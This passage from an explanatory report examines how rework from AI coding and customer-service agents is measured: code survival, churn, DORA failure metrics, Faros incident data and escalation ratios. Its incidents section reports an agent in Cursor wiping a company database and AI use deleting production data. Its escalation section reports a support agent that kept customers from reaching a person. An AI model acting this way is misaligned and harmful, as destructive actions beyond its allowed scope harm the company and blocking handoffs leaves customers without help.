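Here $d_i$ is the number of lines changed at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still unchanged and under observation just before. With each month as one step, the estimate for the example is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Statisticians call the 40 recent lines censored because what happened to them after day 30 is unknown.

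A hazard ratio compares two such curves in one number. The hazard is the chance that a line that has survived so far will change today. If that chance is 2 in 1,000 for human code, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means it is 3 in 1,000 for agents' code. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer. If the ratio stays constant over time, the agents' curve equals the human curve raised to the power of the ratio. For example, if 70% of human lines survive and the ratio is 1.11, about 67% of agents' lines would survive.

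The 1.11 figure is the main estimate from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and compared them within each repository. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so the data are compatible with agents' code lasting somewhat longer than people's or for a clearly shorter time. The raw survival rates, 75.8% for agents' lines and 65.6% for people's, are harder to compare because agents' lines tended to be newer and the counts mix projects that rewrite their code at different speeds.

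Agents' and humans' lines were changed at similar overall rates, but for different reasons. Xia and Miller classified each later commit by its purpose and found that corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) affected agents' lines at 1.49 times the human rate, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. By day 180, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Formatting, release and configuration changes affected agents' lines less often, which may explain why the overall rates were similar. People made slightly more than half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines.

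How agents' code fared relative to human code varied greatly between projects. It fared worse in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with the hazard ratio about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged this way. This fits the concern that unread code causes trouble later, but it is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics that the researchers tested jointly explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

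### Five choices that can change the result

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more fixes to agents' work, while Sawada and colleagues found that bug fixes made up a smaller share of later commits to agents' files. Xia and Miller found similar survival but more corrections. Some of this disagreement may come from the agents themselves. Rahman and colleagues tested how much of it could come from measurement alone.

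The researchers ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. Half of the versions covered Devin. The other half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, grouped together because a developer usually supervises them more closely. In 42 of the 44 estimates for this supervised group, agents' lines lasted longer than human ones, an effect that came mainly from Copilot. For Devin, the analysis could show longer survival, shorter survival or no difference, depending on how it was set up.

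Devin's hazard ratio depends on how the lines are weighted. It is 0.90 when every line counts equally, 1.19 when every pull request does, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive added lines does. One pull request to a project called pdfme dominates the first result. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the main analysis, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, had the same problem. It found that agents' code lasted significantly longer than human code only if each pull request had the same weight.

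Rework can reasonably be measured in lines or in pull requests. Counting lines measures how much text developers rewrite, while counting pull requests measures how often they have to return to finished work. A manager who judges agents by merged pull requests probably wants the pull request count, along with how many lines the largest few contain.

A simple tracker compares the lines of a file by their position, so if someone inserts a line above line 40, it may report a change to line 40 that never happened. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, an estimated 35.9% of the changes reported by this kind of tracker were real, compared with 98.7% for a tracker that followed lines through moves and renamed files.

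Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, found a similar problem over longer periods in 120 TypeScript projects. When moved and edited lines counted as dead, half of all lines were gone within 1.3 years. When Gurov followed lines through moves and edits until someone deleted them, losing half took 3.0 years.

Even a real edit may not fix a bug. One commit to the project lingo.dev restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass the project's automatic checks. A tracker that counts any edit records 128 changes, though only 17 altered the structure of the code. Because the commit message begins with "fix", a keyword rule classifies the whole commit as a bug fix.

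The way changes are labelled can reverse the direction of an estimate. When Rahman and colleagues applied a design like Xia and Miller's to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither differed significantly from 1. In its own test, Xia and Miller's classifier agreed with human labels much better than these keyword rules did, so this doesn't refute their figure of 1.49. But that figure should be checked with a second classifier before anyone relies on it.

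Gurov suggests separating lines by how they are removed or changed. About a quarter of the lines in one large sample disappeared with their whole file or in a bulk edit, usually because of a decision about a feature or module. Another fifth changed in small local edits, which are a better place to look for rework, although they also include ordinary improvements. The measure should exclude generated files and copied third-party code, since one update can replace thousands of lines that nobody on the team wrote.

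In Rahman and colleagues' data, slightly fewer agent lines than human lines were still intact 30 days after merging. This reversed after about 45 to 60 days, and more agent lines than human lines were intact for most of the following months. A 30-day report and a six-month report could therefore rank the same code differently.

A longer follow-up window also changes which pull requests are measured. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up excluded 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the very large one to pdfme, and raised the hazard ratio per line from 0.90 to 1.70. The increase came almost entirely from excluding those pull requests. With the same exclusions but only five months of follow-up, the ratio was 1.72.

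Only 31 of the 215 repositories contained Devin's code, and they had more contributors than the others. If busy projects rewrite all their code sooner, Devin's code will look short-lived regardless of its quality. Comparing agents with people in the same repository avoids this problem, though developers may still give agents the easier tasks.

Individual projects also had opposite results. In one, developers had changed 17.2% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2% of those written by humans. In another, they had changed 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of the humans' lines. A company can't assume that an average from public repositories applies to its own code.

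**The treatment of uncertainty** mattered most for the verdict on Devin. In 22 of the 88 analyses, the researchers compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories. When they treated each line, block or pull request as independent, 15 of the 22 showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for code in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did. The two methods gave the same estimates but different margins of error.

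In an invented example, an agent and a group of people each write 1,000 lines of code in each of ten projects. Developers later change 100 of the people's lines in every project. They also change 100 of the agent's lines in nine of the projects, but in the tenth, the company cancels a feature that the agent built and deletes all 1,000 of the agent's lines.

In total, 19% of the agent's lines and 10% of the people's have changed. If the 20,000 lines were independent, the standard error of that 9-point difference would be about half a point. The difference would then be 18 standard errors from zero, which would be very strong evidence that the agent's lines are more likely to change than the people's.

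But the whole difference comes from one decision about one feature. If each project counts as one observation, nine of the differences are zero and one is 90 points. The average is still 9 points, but its standard error is also 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +29. These data aren't enough to tell whether the agent's code is generally shorter-lived.

The second method, which statisticians call clustering, raised the standard error in the main line-by-line comparison of Devin with people from 0.008 to 0.38 (on the log scale), nearly fiftyfold. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 644,177 lines in that analysis carried about as much information as 300 independent ones. Gurov found that clustering widened the intervals in the TypeScript study by factors of 2.4 to 19. Of the lines that arrived in one commit and later died, two-thirds also died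 together in one commit.

Rahman and colleagues checked the 3 remaining verdicts by randomly shuffling the labels for who wrote each pull request, and 35% of the shuffles produced at least 3 such verdicts. This doesn't prove that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because the comparison within shared repositories could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

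An organisation should settle all five choices before it looks at its results, or it will be tempted to keep the version that flatters its agent. The web shop might write down the following:

| Choice | The web shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One merged pull request, whatever its size |
| Window | 30 and 90 days, counting only pull requests old enough to have completed the window |
| What counts as a change | A revert that names the merge, or a later change that a reader confirms as a correction |
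| Comparison group | Human pull requests of a similar kind, merged in the same repositories and months |
| Uncertainty | An interval from repeatedly resampling whole repositories |

With only three or four repositories, that interval will be unreliable. The shop would do better to report the raw counts for each repository and read the individual failures.

### Churn

Many engineering dashboards report churn, a simpler measure than code survival, which is the share of new code that developers change soon after writing it. GitClear (2024), a company that sells software for analysing developers' work, did much to popularise churn as a warning about AI. Its report covered 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and counted a line as churn if it was reverted or updated within two weeks of being written. It projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant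 Code Quality Report* (2025) again described a rise in short-term churn.

These reports were useful early warnings, but a rise across all code over several years doesn't show that AI-written lines are the ones being replaced. *Will It Survive?* compared AI-written and human-written code more directly. Within 14 days of merging, developers had changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of those written by people. GitClear measures a slightly different period, starting when someone writes the line, so its figures can include edits made during review.

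GitClear's later findings are more mixed. Its *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists a January 2026 finding that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. The share of their code that churns could therefore be higher or lower than a non-user's, depending on where in the range they fall. If 10% of a non-user's new lines churn, a heavy user's share would be 20% with 4 times the durable code and about 9% with 10 times. GitClear also notes that the gap partly reflects who uses AI most. After a further analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, its chief executive, Bill Harding, told the trade publication LeadDev that churn had risen "only somewhat".

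The choice of denominator can mislead too. Kraishan measured churn as follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, using each pull request's most-changed file, and found a median of 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. This roughly tenfold gap seems to come largely from pull request size, because Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. The calculation is rough, but Kraishan's comparison of raw follow-up commits also found only a negligible difference.

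Even a well-measured churn rate doesn't separate repairs from useful rebuilding. A developer who merges a plain version of the invoice page on Monday produces churn on Wednesday whether they add currency symbols or fix wrong dates. A quick return to merged code may continue the original work rather than hastily repair it. Devin returned to its own code a median of 2.8 days after merging, and of the 20 returns that Rahman and colleagues read, 14 belonged to the work of the original pull request: 7 continued the same feature or fix, and 7 were the next item in a planned series.

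Low churn is also ambiguous. In Sawada and colleagues' study, agents' files received about half as many commits in their first month as human files did. This could mean that the agents' files needed less work, but the researchers point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, or some of the files may be unused.

A team that uses churn should therefore read a random sample each month of new lines that were changed soon after they were added, and sort the changes into corrections, continued work and formatting changes. If corrections make up a quarter of the sample and churn is 12%, corrections account for about 3% of new lines.

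## Failed deployments and emergency fixes

A fault that appears only after deployment usually causes more work than one a colleague spots in the code base, because engineers have to drop other tasks to deal with it and customer service has to answer complaints. The best-known measures of such failures come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Two of them, the change failure rate and the deployment rework rate, are indicators of rework.

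### DORA's five measures

DORA once stood for DevOps Research and Assessment. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together. The programme published its first study in 2014 and became part of Google Cloud in 2018. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey, who leads the programme, sorts five measures into two groups:

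| Measure | What it records | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to running it in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | Instability |
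| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident in production | Instability |

The intervention is usually a rollback, which puts the previous version back on the live systems, or an urgent fix. As formulas, the two instability measures are

$$\text{change failure rate} = \frac{\text{deployments that needed immediate intervention}}{\text{all deployments}}$$

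$$\text{deployment rework rate} = \frac{\text{unplanned deployments made because of an incident}}{\text{all deployments}}$$

Take a month in which the web shop makes 47 planned deployments. One of them carries an agent's rewrite of the invoice page and breaks the checkout for customers abroad. The repair takes three more deployments:

1. At 14:20 the engineers roll the release back.
2. At 17:00 they release a corrected version. The checkout works, but invoices now lack the tax line.
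3. At 18:10 they release a second correction, which holds.

The shop has now made 50 deployments. Two of them, the original release and the first correction, needed immediate intervention, so the change failure rate is 2/50, or 4%. Three were unplanned and resulted from the incident, so the deployment rework rate is 3/50, or 6%. The failure raised deployment frequency from 47 to 50, which a throughput dashboard would show as a small improvement.

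These results depend on how the shop releases software, so two teams with the same failures can report different rates. Some systems roll back by sending customers to the old version, which is still running, and this may not count as a deployment. If it doesn't, the shop would have 49 deployments, of which 2 failed and 2 were unplanned, and both rates would be 4.1%.

Neither rate measures labour, so a rollback that takes one engineer five minutes counts the same as a failure that keeps six people busy until midnight. Recovery time helps a little, but it measures elapsed time, not how many people worked on the fix. If a developer spends the next week rewriting the invoice page and releases it in a planned deployment, neither rate counts that rework.

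### Why DORA added a second instability measure

DORA's researchers look for groups of survey answers that rise and fall together, and treat each group as a sign of one underlying quality. In 2014 they considered four measures of "IT performance": deployment frequency, lead time, recovery time and change failure rate. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other three, so the researchers left it out of that year's definition.

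From 2015 the change failure rate was paired with recovery time under the heading of stability, but the fit remained poor. *DORA 2025* (2025), by RedMonk, an analyst firm with Google as a client, describes the change failure rate as a persistent outlier. In 2023 DORA narrowed its definition of recovery time, which had until then covered both failures caused by a team's own changes and outside events such as a data-centre outage.

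By 2024 the researchers suspected that the change failure rate was a proxy for how much rework a team has to do, so they added the deployment rework rate to test this. These two metrics became the instability group, and recovery time moved to the throughput group.

This history is a reason not to judge agents by a single DORA figure. Harvey writes that speed and stability go together for most teams, but the 2014 result shows that a team's failure rate can't be inferred from how fast it delivers. RedMonk would expect unplanned deployments to outnumber failed ones, as they did at the web shop. When a team reports the reverse, it may be repairing failures without new deployments, or labelling urgent fixes as planned work.

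### More deployments can hide more failures

A team makes 100 deployments in a quarter, and 5 fail. After it adopts agents, it makes 300 deployments, and 12 fail. Its change failure rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but it has more than twice as many failures to respond to.

The failure rate falls whenever deployments grow faster than failures. Here deployments tripled and failures grew 2.4-fold, so the rate fell to 2.4/3, or 80%, of its old value, and a chart of the rate alone would show steady progress. To keep failures at 5, the team would have had to cut its rate to 1.7%.

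The extra deployments may also differ from the old ones. If the agents' 200 additional deployments were all small text edits and none failed, then all 12 failures came from the other 100, whose failure rate rose from 5% to 12% while the team's overall rate fell to 4%. This case-mix problem is one reason Harvey advises applying the measures to one application or service at a time instead of combining them across an organisation.

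According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges in a month. The increase prompted the company to review its quality and reliability controls, including testing and rollback capacity. If deployments double along with merges and the failure rate stays the same, on-call engineers will have twice as many failures to handle.

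The size of each release affects the rate as well. If every change has the same chance $p$ of causing a failure, independently of the others, a deployment that bundles $k$ changes fails with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 1%, a release of 10 changes fails 9.6% of the time and a release of 5 changes fails 4.9% of the time. A team releasing 100 changes can expect about one failed deployment whether it makes 10 releases of 10 or 20 releases of 5. Halving the release size therefore nearly halves the change failure rate, even if the code is no better. Smaller releases are still a good idea because a fault is easier to find among 5 changes than among 10, but the team shouldn't credit its agents with the lower rate.

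A different problem for small teams is that they have too few deployments to measure a quarterly failure rate reliably. In DORA's 2025 survey, about 55% of respondents reported deploying once a week or less often. A service with one deployment a week makes 13 in a quarter, so each failure adds nearly 8 percentage points to its failure rate. If its true failure rate is 10%, its measured rate will be 0% in about 25% of quarters and 23% or more in about 13% of them. A manager who compares one quarter before an agent's arrival with one after it will mostly see differences due to chance.

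These are all reasons to print the number of failures and the number of deployments beside the rate. Harvey also warns that teams are more likely to game such measures once managers set them as goals.

### Failures that surface late

The change failure rate covers deployments that need immediate intervention, so a team that automates the calculation has to decide how long "immediate" lasts. For example, the team might link an incident to any deployment in the preceding 24 hours. If a fault takes longer than that to appear, the deployment that caused it is still recorded as a success.

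A faulty deployment can take months to cause a failure. On 13 November 2026 an outage hit Microsoft's Outlook and Teams. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's initial report, which said that a fix released in July to the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365 contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The bug was in production worldwide for more than three months before that load arrived. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so it isn't evidence about agents' code, but it does show that tracking failures for only 24 hours, or even 30 days, after a deployment can miss a very large one.

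The deployment rework rate works better for late failures because nobody has to identify the faulty deployment. An emergency release in November counts in November, regardless of which deployment introduced the bug. The drawback is that the rework is counted later than the work that caused it. A company that put few limits on its agents in July and tightened its reviews in October would see its rate rise just after the improvement.

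### Tracing an incident to one change

Say an agent adds a slow database query to the web shop's invoice page, and nothing happens for two weeks. Then a colleague in marketing launches a sale, traffic triples and the checkout stops responding. The query, the sale and the lack of spare capacity all contributed. Three common ways of assigning the blame give different answers:

- A tool that blames the latest deployment picks the marketing page, which would have been harmless without the query.
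- A review after the incident may name the query as the root cause, if the reviewers look that far back.
- A record that lists every contributing change counts the agent, the colleague and perhaps whoever set the server capacity.

Blaming an incident on the latest deployment becomes less reliable as teams deploy more often. If a team deploys every hour, every incident has a deployment in the hour before it, whether or not the two are related. A deployment can also contain ten changes, three of them written by agents, so correctly matching an incident to a deployment doesn't show whether an agent was at fault.

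People who expect AI to break things may blame it for an outage without checking the cause. In October 2025, a failure of the database service DynamoDB spread through Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on which of several processes finishes first. It occurred in the automated management of internet addresses and led the system to erase DynamoDB's regional address. AI-written code was not the published cause, and Hall argues that blaming AI for every outage obscures the mechanisms that made the outage possible.

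*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Survey figures like this depend on how well each organisation traces outages to AI code. This one also counts a company with one outage in 10,000 deployments the same as a company with one every week, so it can't be used as a failure rate.

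Agents can also cause incidents without deploying anything. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The article is a weak source for the details, since it wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Gene Kim, an early collaborator on the research that became DORA, is a better source for the general problem. He is enthusiastic about AI coding, but in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report he writes that he has seen AI use lead to deleted production data.

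The change failure rate doesn't include incidents in which an agent deletes data by running a command on a live system, because the agent hasn't deployed anything. If engineers restore the data from a backup, the deployment rework rate may not include the repair either. A company whose agents have access to live systems therefore needs an incident log that covers their direct actions. For each incident, the log should list the changes and commands that contributed, who or what made or ran them, and whether a person had reviewed them.

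### What DORA found about AI

DORA's evidence on AI comes from surveys of technology workers about their own work and the service they work on. In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% higher instability.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and also drew on more than 100 hours of qualitative data. About 90% of respondents used AI at work. The link between AI adoption and throughput had turned positive, but people with higher AI adoption still reported more instability.

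The sizes of the 2024 and 2025 effects can't be compared, so these figures don't show whether the instability problem grew or shrank between the two surveys. DORA expressed the 2025 effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely respondents' answers vary, and all of its estimates were small. For example, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a team from the 50th percentile of the instability ranking to about the 54th. Speaking of the year's better results, Harvey told the trade publication TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

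Both instability measures are shares of deployments, so more deployments should tend to lower them, which makes the instability finding more worrying. If a team makes 10% more deployments and the share that fails also rises by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%, the number of failed deployments rises by 21%.

The survey can't show whether AI adoption or instability came first, though, because each person answered only once. The researchers compared people with the same traits, environment and processes as far as the survey could capture them, but teams with unstable systems might turn to AI because they are short of time. The respondents also judged their own services, and higher AI adoption went with reports of both better code quality and more instability. RedMonk doubts that developers can accurately report on the performance of their team and product from their position.

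The measure of AI adoption combines people's answers about how much they relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they met a problem, and how much they trusted its output. A developer who uses AI all day but distrusts its output and checks everything therefore scores lower than an equally heavy user who trusts it. Some of the instability could come from trust instead of use, and the combined score can't separate the two.

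The biggest limitation for a report about agents is that 61% of respondents never used AI in what DORA calls agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. The 2025 finding is therefore mostly about chat assistants and code completion, in versions now well over a year old.

In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still advising website visitors on what to do while they waited for the 2026 survey. According to Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, the programme announced in early September 2026 that it would not run a survey or publish an annual report that year, because it wanted to work faster and rely more on observation. Circei runs Waydev, which sells engineering measurement, and says readers should discount vendors' claims accordingly. He regrets losing a comparison group from a party with nothing to sell. Google, which runs DORA, does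 sell AI tools and cloud services, but DORA's definitions are public and anyone can calculate its metrics.

### Faros AI's production records

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) used records from companies' own systems instead of a survey. The data cover 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, with an analysis date of March 2026. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI adoption with the two quarters of highest adoption:

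| Measure | Change from low to high AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Average pull request size | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

Faros sells tools for measuring and controlling engineering work, and its report recommends the kind of monitoring and guardrails that such tools provide. That is a reason to check the method, though not to dismiss the data. AI adoption mostly rose over the two years, so comparing quarters of low and high adoption is close to comparing earlier quarters with later ones. The result therefore also reflects anything else that changed in that time, such as the workforce, the products or the way companies log incidents. Faros used no comparison group of the kind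 that He and colleagues and Demirer and colleagues used.

Faros also reported only measures that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its results leave out measures without a significant correlation. The published results include neither the change failure rate nor the deployment rework rate. Only about 10% of the dataset records deployments, and in that part, deployments per week fell by about 11%.

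The figures provide little evidence about autonomous agents, which opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Faros attributes a pull request to an agent only if the agent wrote and submitted it without a person starting the process. The report mainly describes developers who work with AI tools, including editors in which an agent applies changes directly.

### Do the incident figures add up?

The most striking number in the report is the 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, which Faros describes as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident for every merge. It doesn't follow from the other figures. If incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have changed by a factor of

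$$\frac{1 + 0.579}{1 + 0.162} \approx 1.36$$

That is a rise of about 36%. By the same calculation, 54% more bugs and 16.2% more pull requests imply a rise of about 33% in bugs per pull request, close to the published 28.7%.

A change in the number of developers could explain some of the gap, because the incident count is a total while merged pull requests are counted per developer. It could explain all of the gap only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%.

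Averaging is a likelier explanation. Faros calculated the change for each team separately but does not explain how it combined the results. An average of ratios can be far from the ratio of the averages, as an invented set of four teams shows:

| | Incidents | Merged pull requests | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1 to 3, each | 10 → 15 (+50%) | 100 → 150 (+50%) | 0.10 → 0.10 (no change) |
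| Team 4 | 10 → 18 (+80%) | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 0.10 → 0.90 (+800%) |
| Average of the four changes | +57.5% | +17.5% | +200% |
| All four teams added together | 40 → 63 (+57.5%) | 400 → 470 (+17.5%) | 0.10 → 0.134 (+34%) |

Three of the four teams have the same incident rate as before, but the average change is a tripling because the fourth team almost stopped merging. Faros excluded outliers, so a single team this extreme probably doesn't explain its result, but a larger number of milder cases would have a similar effect. Teams that started with very few incidents also raise the average, since going from one incident to four is a 300% increase.

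The measures may also come from different subsets of companies. A company can appear in the pull request figures without having connected its incident system, but the ratio can include only companies with both kinds of data. If those companies happened to do worse, the ratio would rise more than the separate totals suggest.

The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is the safer number to quote because it isn't divided by another changing quantity. Even so, it may reflect a larger volume of code more than worse code. Pull requests were 51.3% larger and 16.2% more numerous per developer, which implies roughly 76% more changed lines per developer. By this rough estimate, incidents per changed line fell by about a tenth. Faros leaves open whether the deterioration would remain after adjusting for pull request size. Either way, on-call engineers have more incidents to handle.

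Newer evidence from earlier in the process is more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated workflows that ran in August 2026 on CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. The success rate on main branches, the versions that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches faster. CircleCI is a vendor too, and its data mostly covers failures that the checks caught. A build can pass every test and still fail after release, so a higher success rate doesn't contradict a rise in incidents.

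### Does good engineering protect a team?

DORA and Faros disagree about who suffers from the instability. DORA says AI amplifies whatever an organisation already does well or badly. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) argues that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) likewise says that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid". DORA's May 2026 report on the return on AI investment makes the same argument, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026).

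Faros found that organisations with strong engineering before AI saw the same decline in quality as other organisations. It attributes its disagreement with surveys to their reliance on how developers feel, since developers feel productive long before incidents and review queues begin to affect them.

That explanation is incomplete, because DORA's respondents did report more instability. There is little published evidence on either side of the dispute over whether good practice reduces it. DORA presents its explanations of the 2025 pattern as hypotheses. Kim's foreword cites Adidas, where teams with loosely connected systems and fast feedback gained 20% to 30% in productivity from AI, while teams tied to a slow central system gained little or nothing. Those gains are in throughput, measured by commits, pull requests and speed of delivery, and throughput can rise along with failures.

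About 40% of DORA's respondents belonged to two groups with good throughput and low instability, when nearly everyone used AI. Teams can evidently use AI and still produce stable software, but that doesn't establish that better practices kept those teams stable.

Faros states its conclusion about mature organisations firmly, but its description of the method does not explain how it separated them from the rest. It also measured percentage changes, which may account for much of the disagreement. If a strong team's failure rate goes from 2% to 4% after it adopts AI, and a weak team's goes from 10% to 20%, both rates have doubled, so Faros would count the two teams as equally worse off. Yet the strong team has only 2 more failures per 100 deployments, while the weak team has 10 more, so the strong team is better protected in absolute terms.

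Other evidence tends to support DORA but doesn't settle the question. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, analysed 28 million CircleCI workflows and found that average throughput had risen by 59%, with almost all of the gain at the top teams. This finding doesn't show whether those teams also break less. TechIntelPro's *Perforce 2026 DevOps Report* (2026) describes a software vendor's survey of 820 technology professionals, more than half of them senior executives. In the survey, 70% said that the maturity of their DevOps practices directly influenced their success with AI. This is the respondents' opinion about causes, and the executives among them have reason to favour practices they paid for.

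Xia and Miller's study of open-source code is more relevant, because agents' code fared worse in projects that merged more changes without review. However, they tracked changes to lines of code, not failures in production.

A fair test would sort teams by their testing and review practices before they adopt AI, so that later failures cannot influence the sorting. It would follow the same services for at least six months and report failures, deployments and hours spent on repairs. If the teams with stronger practices had a smaller rise in failures per 100 deployments, DORA's advice would be worth funding. If their repair hours rose as much as other teams', better testing alone would not be enough to handle the extra volume.

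## Escalations from customer-service agents to people

A customer-service agent that can't finish a conversation can pass it to a person, which the trade calls an escalation or a handoff. The escalation ratio measures how often this happens:

$$\text{escalation ratio} = \frac{\text{conversations handed to a person}}{\text{all conversations the agent took part in}}$$

An escalation causes rework when the person taking over has to ask for the same details again or undo something the agent did. The handover itself isn't rework, because the agent doesn't present the conversation as finished. The bigger risk is that the agent closes a conversation it should have handed over, and someone has to redo it later or the customer goes without help.

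Companies calculate escalation rates with different denominators. Microsoft's dashboards divide escalations by "engaged" sessions only, according to its *Agent business value metrics reference*. *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, by MetaCTO, which builds agents to order, cites Salesforce figures in which agents resolved seven in ten chats without a person and escalated 32%. Those add up to more than 100% because the denominators differ. When the denominators match, the escalation rate is 100% minus the containment rate, so a customer who gives up before reaching a person raises containment and lowers escalation.

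### Salesforce's 1% handoff rate

The business-software company Salesforce put its own agent, Agentforce, on its help site in October 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*, the team celebrated when only 1% of conversations reached a person. But when the team read the conversations, it found that customers had wanted to reach a person and "the agent kept trying," said Bernard Slowey, who led the project.

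*Agentic AI doesn't spell the end of human call centre workers* (Tredger, 2025) quotes another Salesforce executive, Jim Roth, who admitted that aiming for a 1% escalation rate had made people too hard to reach. The company made it easier to reach a person, and the rate rose to about 5%. Its chief digital officer told VentureBeat that customer satisfaction went up. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025) gives the rate as 4% and says the company did not aim to lower it.

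At 45,000 conversations a week, a rise in the handoff rate from 1% to 5% means 2,250 handoffs instead of 450. Salesforce hasn't published how many of the extra 1,800 customers needed a person. The agent resolved 84% of queries and handed over about 5%, so if both figures have the same denominator, about 11% of conversations, or about 5,000 a week, ended with neither a resolution nor a handoff. Some of those customers probably found the answer elsewhere, and some probably needed a person and never got one.

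The same agent also escalated conversations unnecessarily. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025), when customers asked for help with a product called "live chat", the agent treated this as a request for a human. Other handoffs were deliberate, because the company had told the agent to send every question about renewals to a person, even if the agent could have answered it well.

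A high escalation ratio can come from a weak agent, a misreading, a company rule or a hard mix of cases. MetaCTO recommends splitting the ratio by type of task. An agent that escalates 60% of one task and 8% of another may be handing over the work it does badly. The same rate for every task usually means that the agent uses one confidence threshold for all of them.

### Missed and unneeded escalations

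To judge an agent's escalations, a company has to know which conversations needed a person. A missed escalation is one that needed a person and didn't reach one. An unneeded escalation reached a person although the agent could have dealt with it. Suppose agents X and Y each receive 100 conversations, of which 30 need a person:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person, escalated | 20 | 28 |
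| Needed a person, not escalated (missed) | 10 | 2 |
| Did not need a person, escalated (unneeded) | 0 | 12 |
| Did not need a person, not escalated | 70 | 58 |
| Escalation ratio | 20% | 40% |

X has the better-looking ratio and never wastes a colleague's time, but it leaves five times as many customers without the help they need. The ratio hides this because the two kinds of error cancel out:

$$\text{escalated} = \text{needed} - \text{missed} + \text{unneeded}$$

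Even a ratio of exactly 30% would not show that an agent had escalated the right conversations. It could have failed to escalate 15 that needed a person and escalated 15 others needlessly.

Replacing X with Y prevents 8 missed escalations and adds 12 unneeded ones, which is worthwhile if a missed escalation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as an unneeded one. It usually does, because an unneeded handoff may take five minutes of someone's time, while a missed one can mean a second conversation, a parcel sent to the wrong address or a lost customer. The exception is a department so short of staff that Y's 20 extra handoffs would make everyone wait.

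These counts depend on what "needed a person" means. Salesforce accepts a handoff when a customer simply prefers to talk to a human. If 5 more customers whom X didn't hand off had preferred a human, counting that preference as a need would raise X's missed escalations from 10 to 15 without any change in its behaviour.

The table also ignores timing. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early paper on predicting when a chatbot should hand over to a person, treated a slightly early handoff as acceptable rather than a complete mistake. A late handoff is worse, but it still appears in the table's top row as a correct decision.

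### The Alibaba experiment

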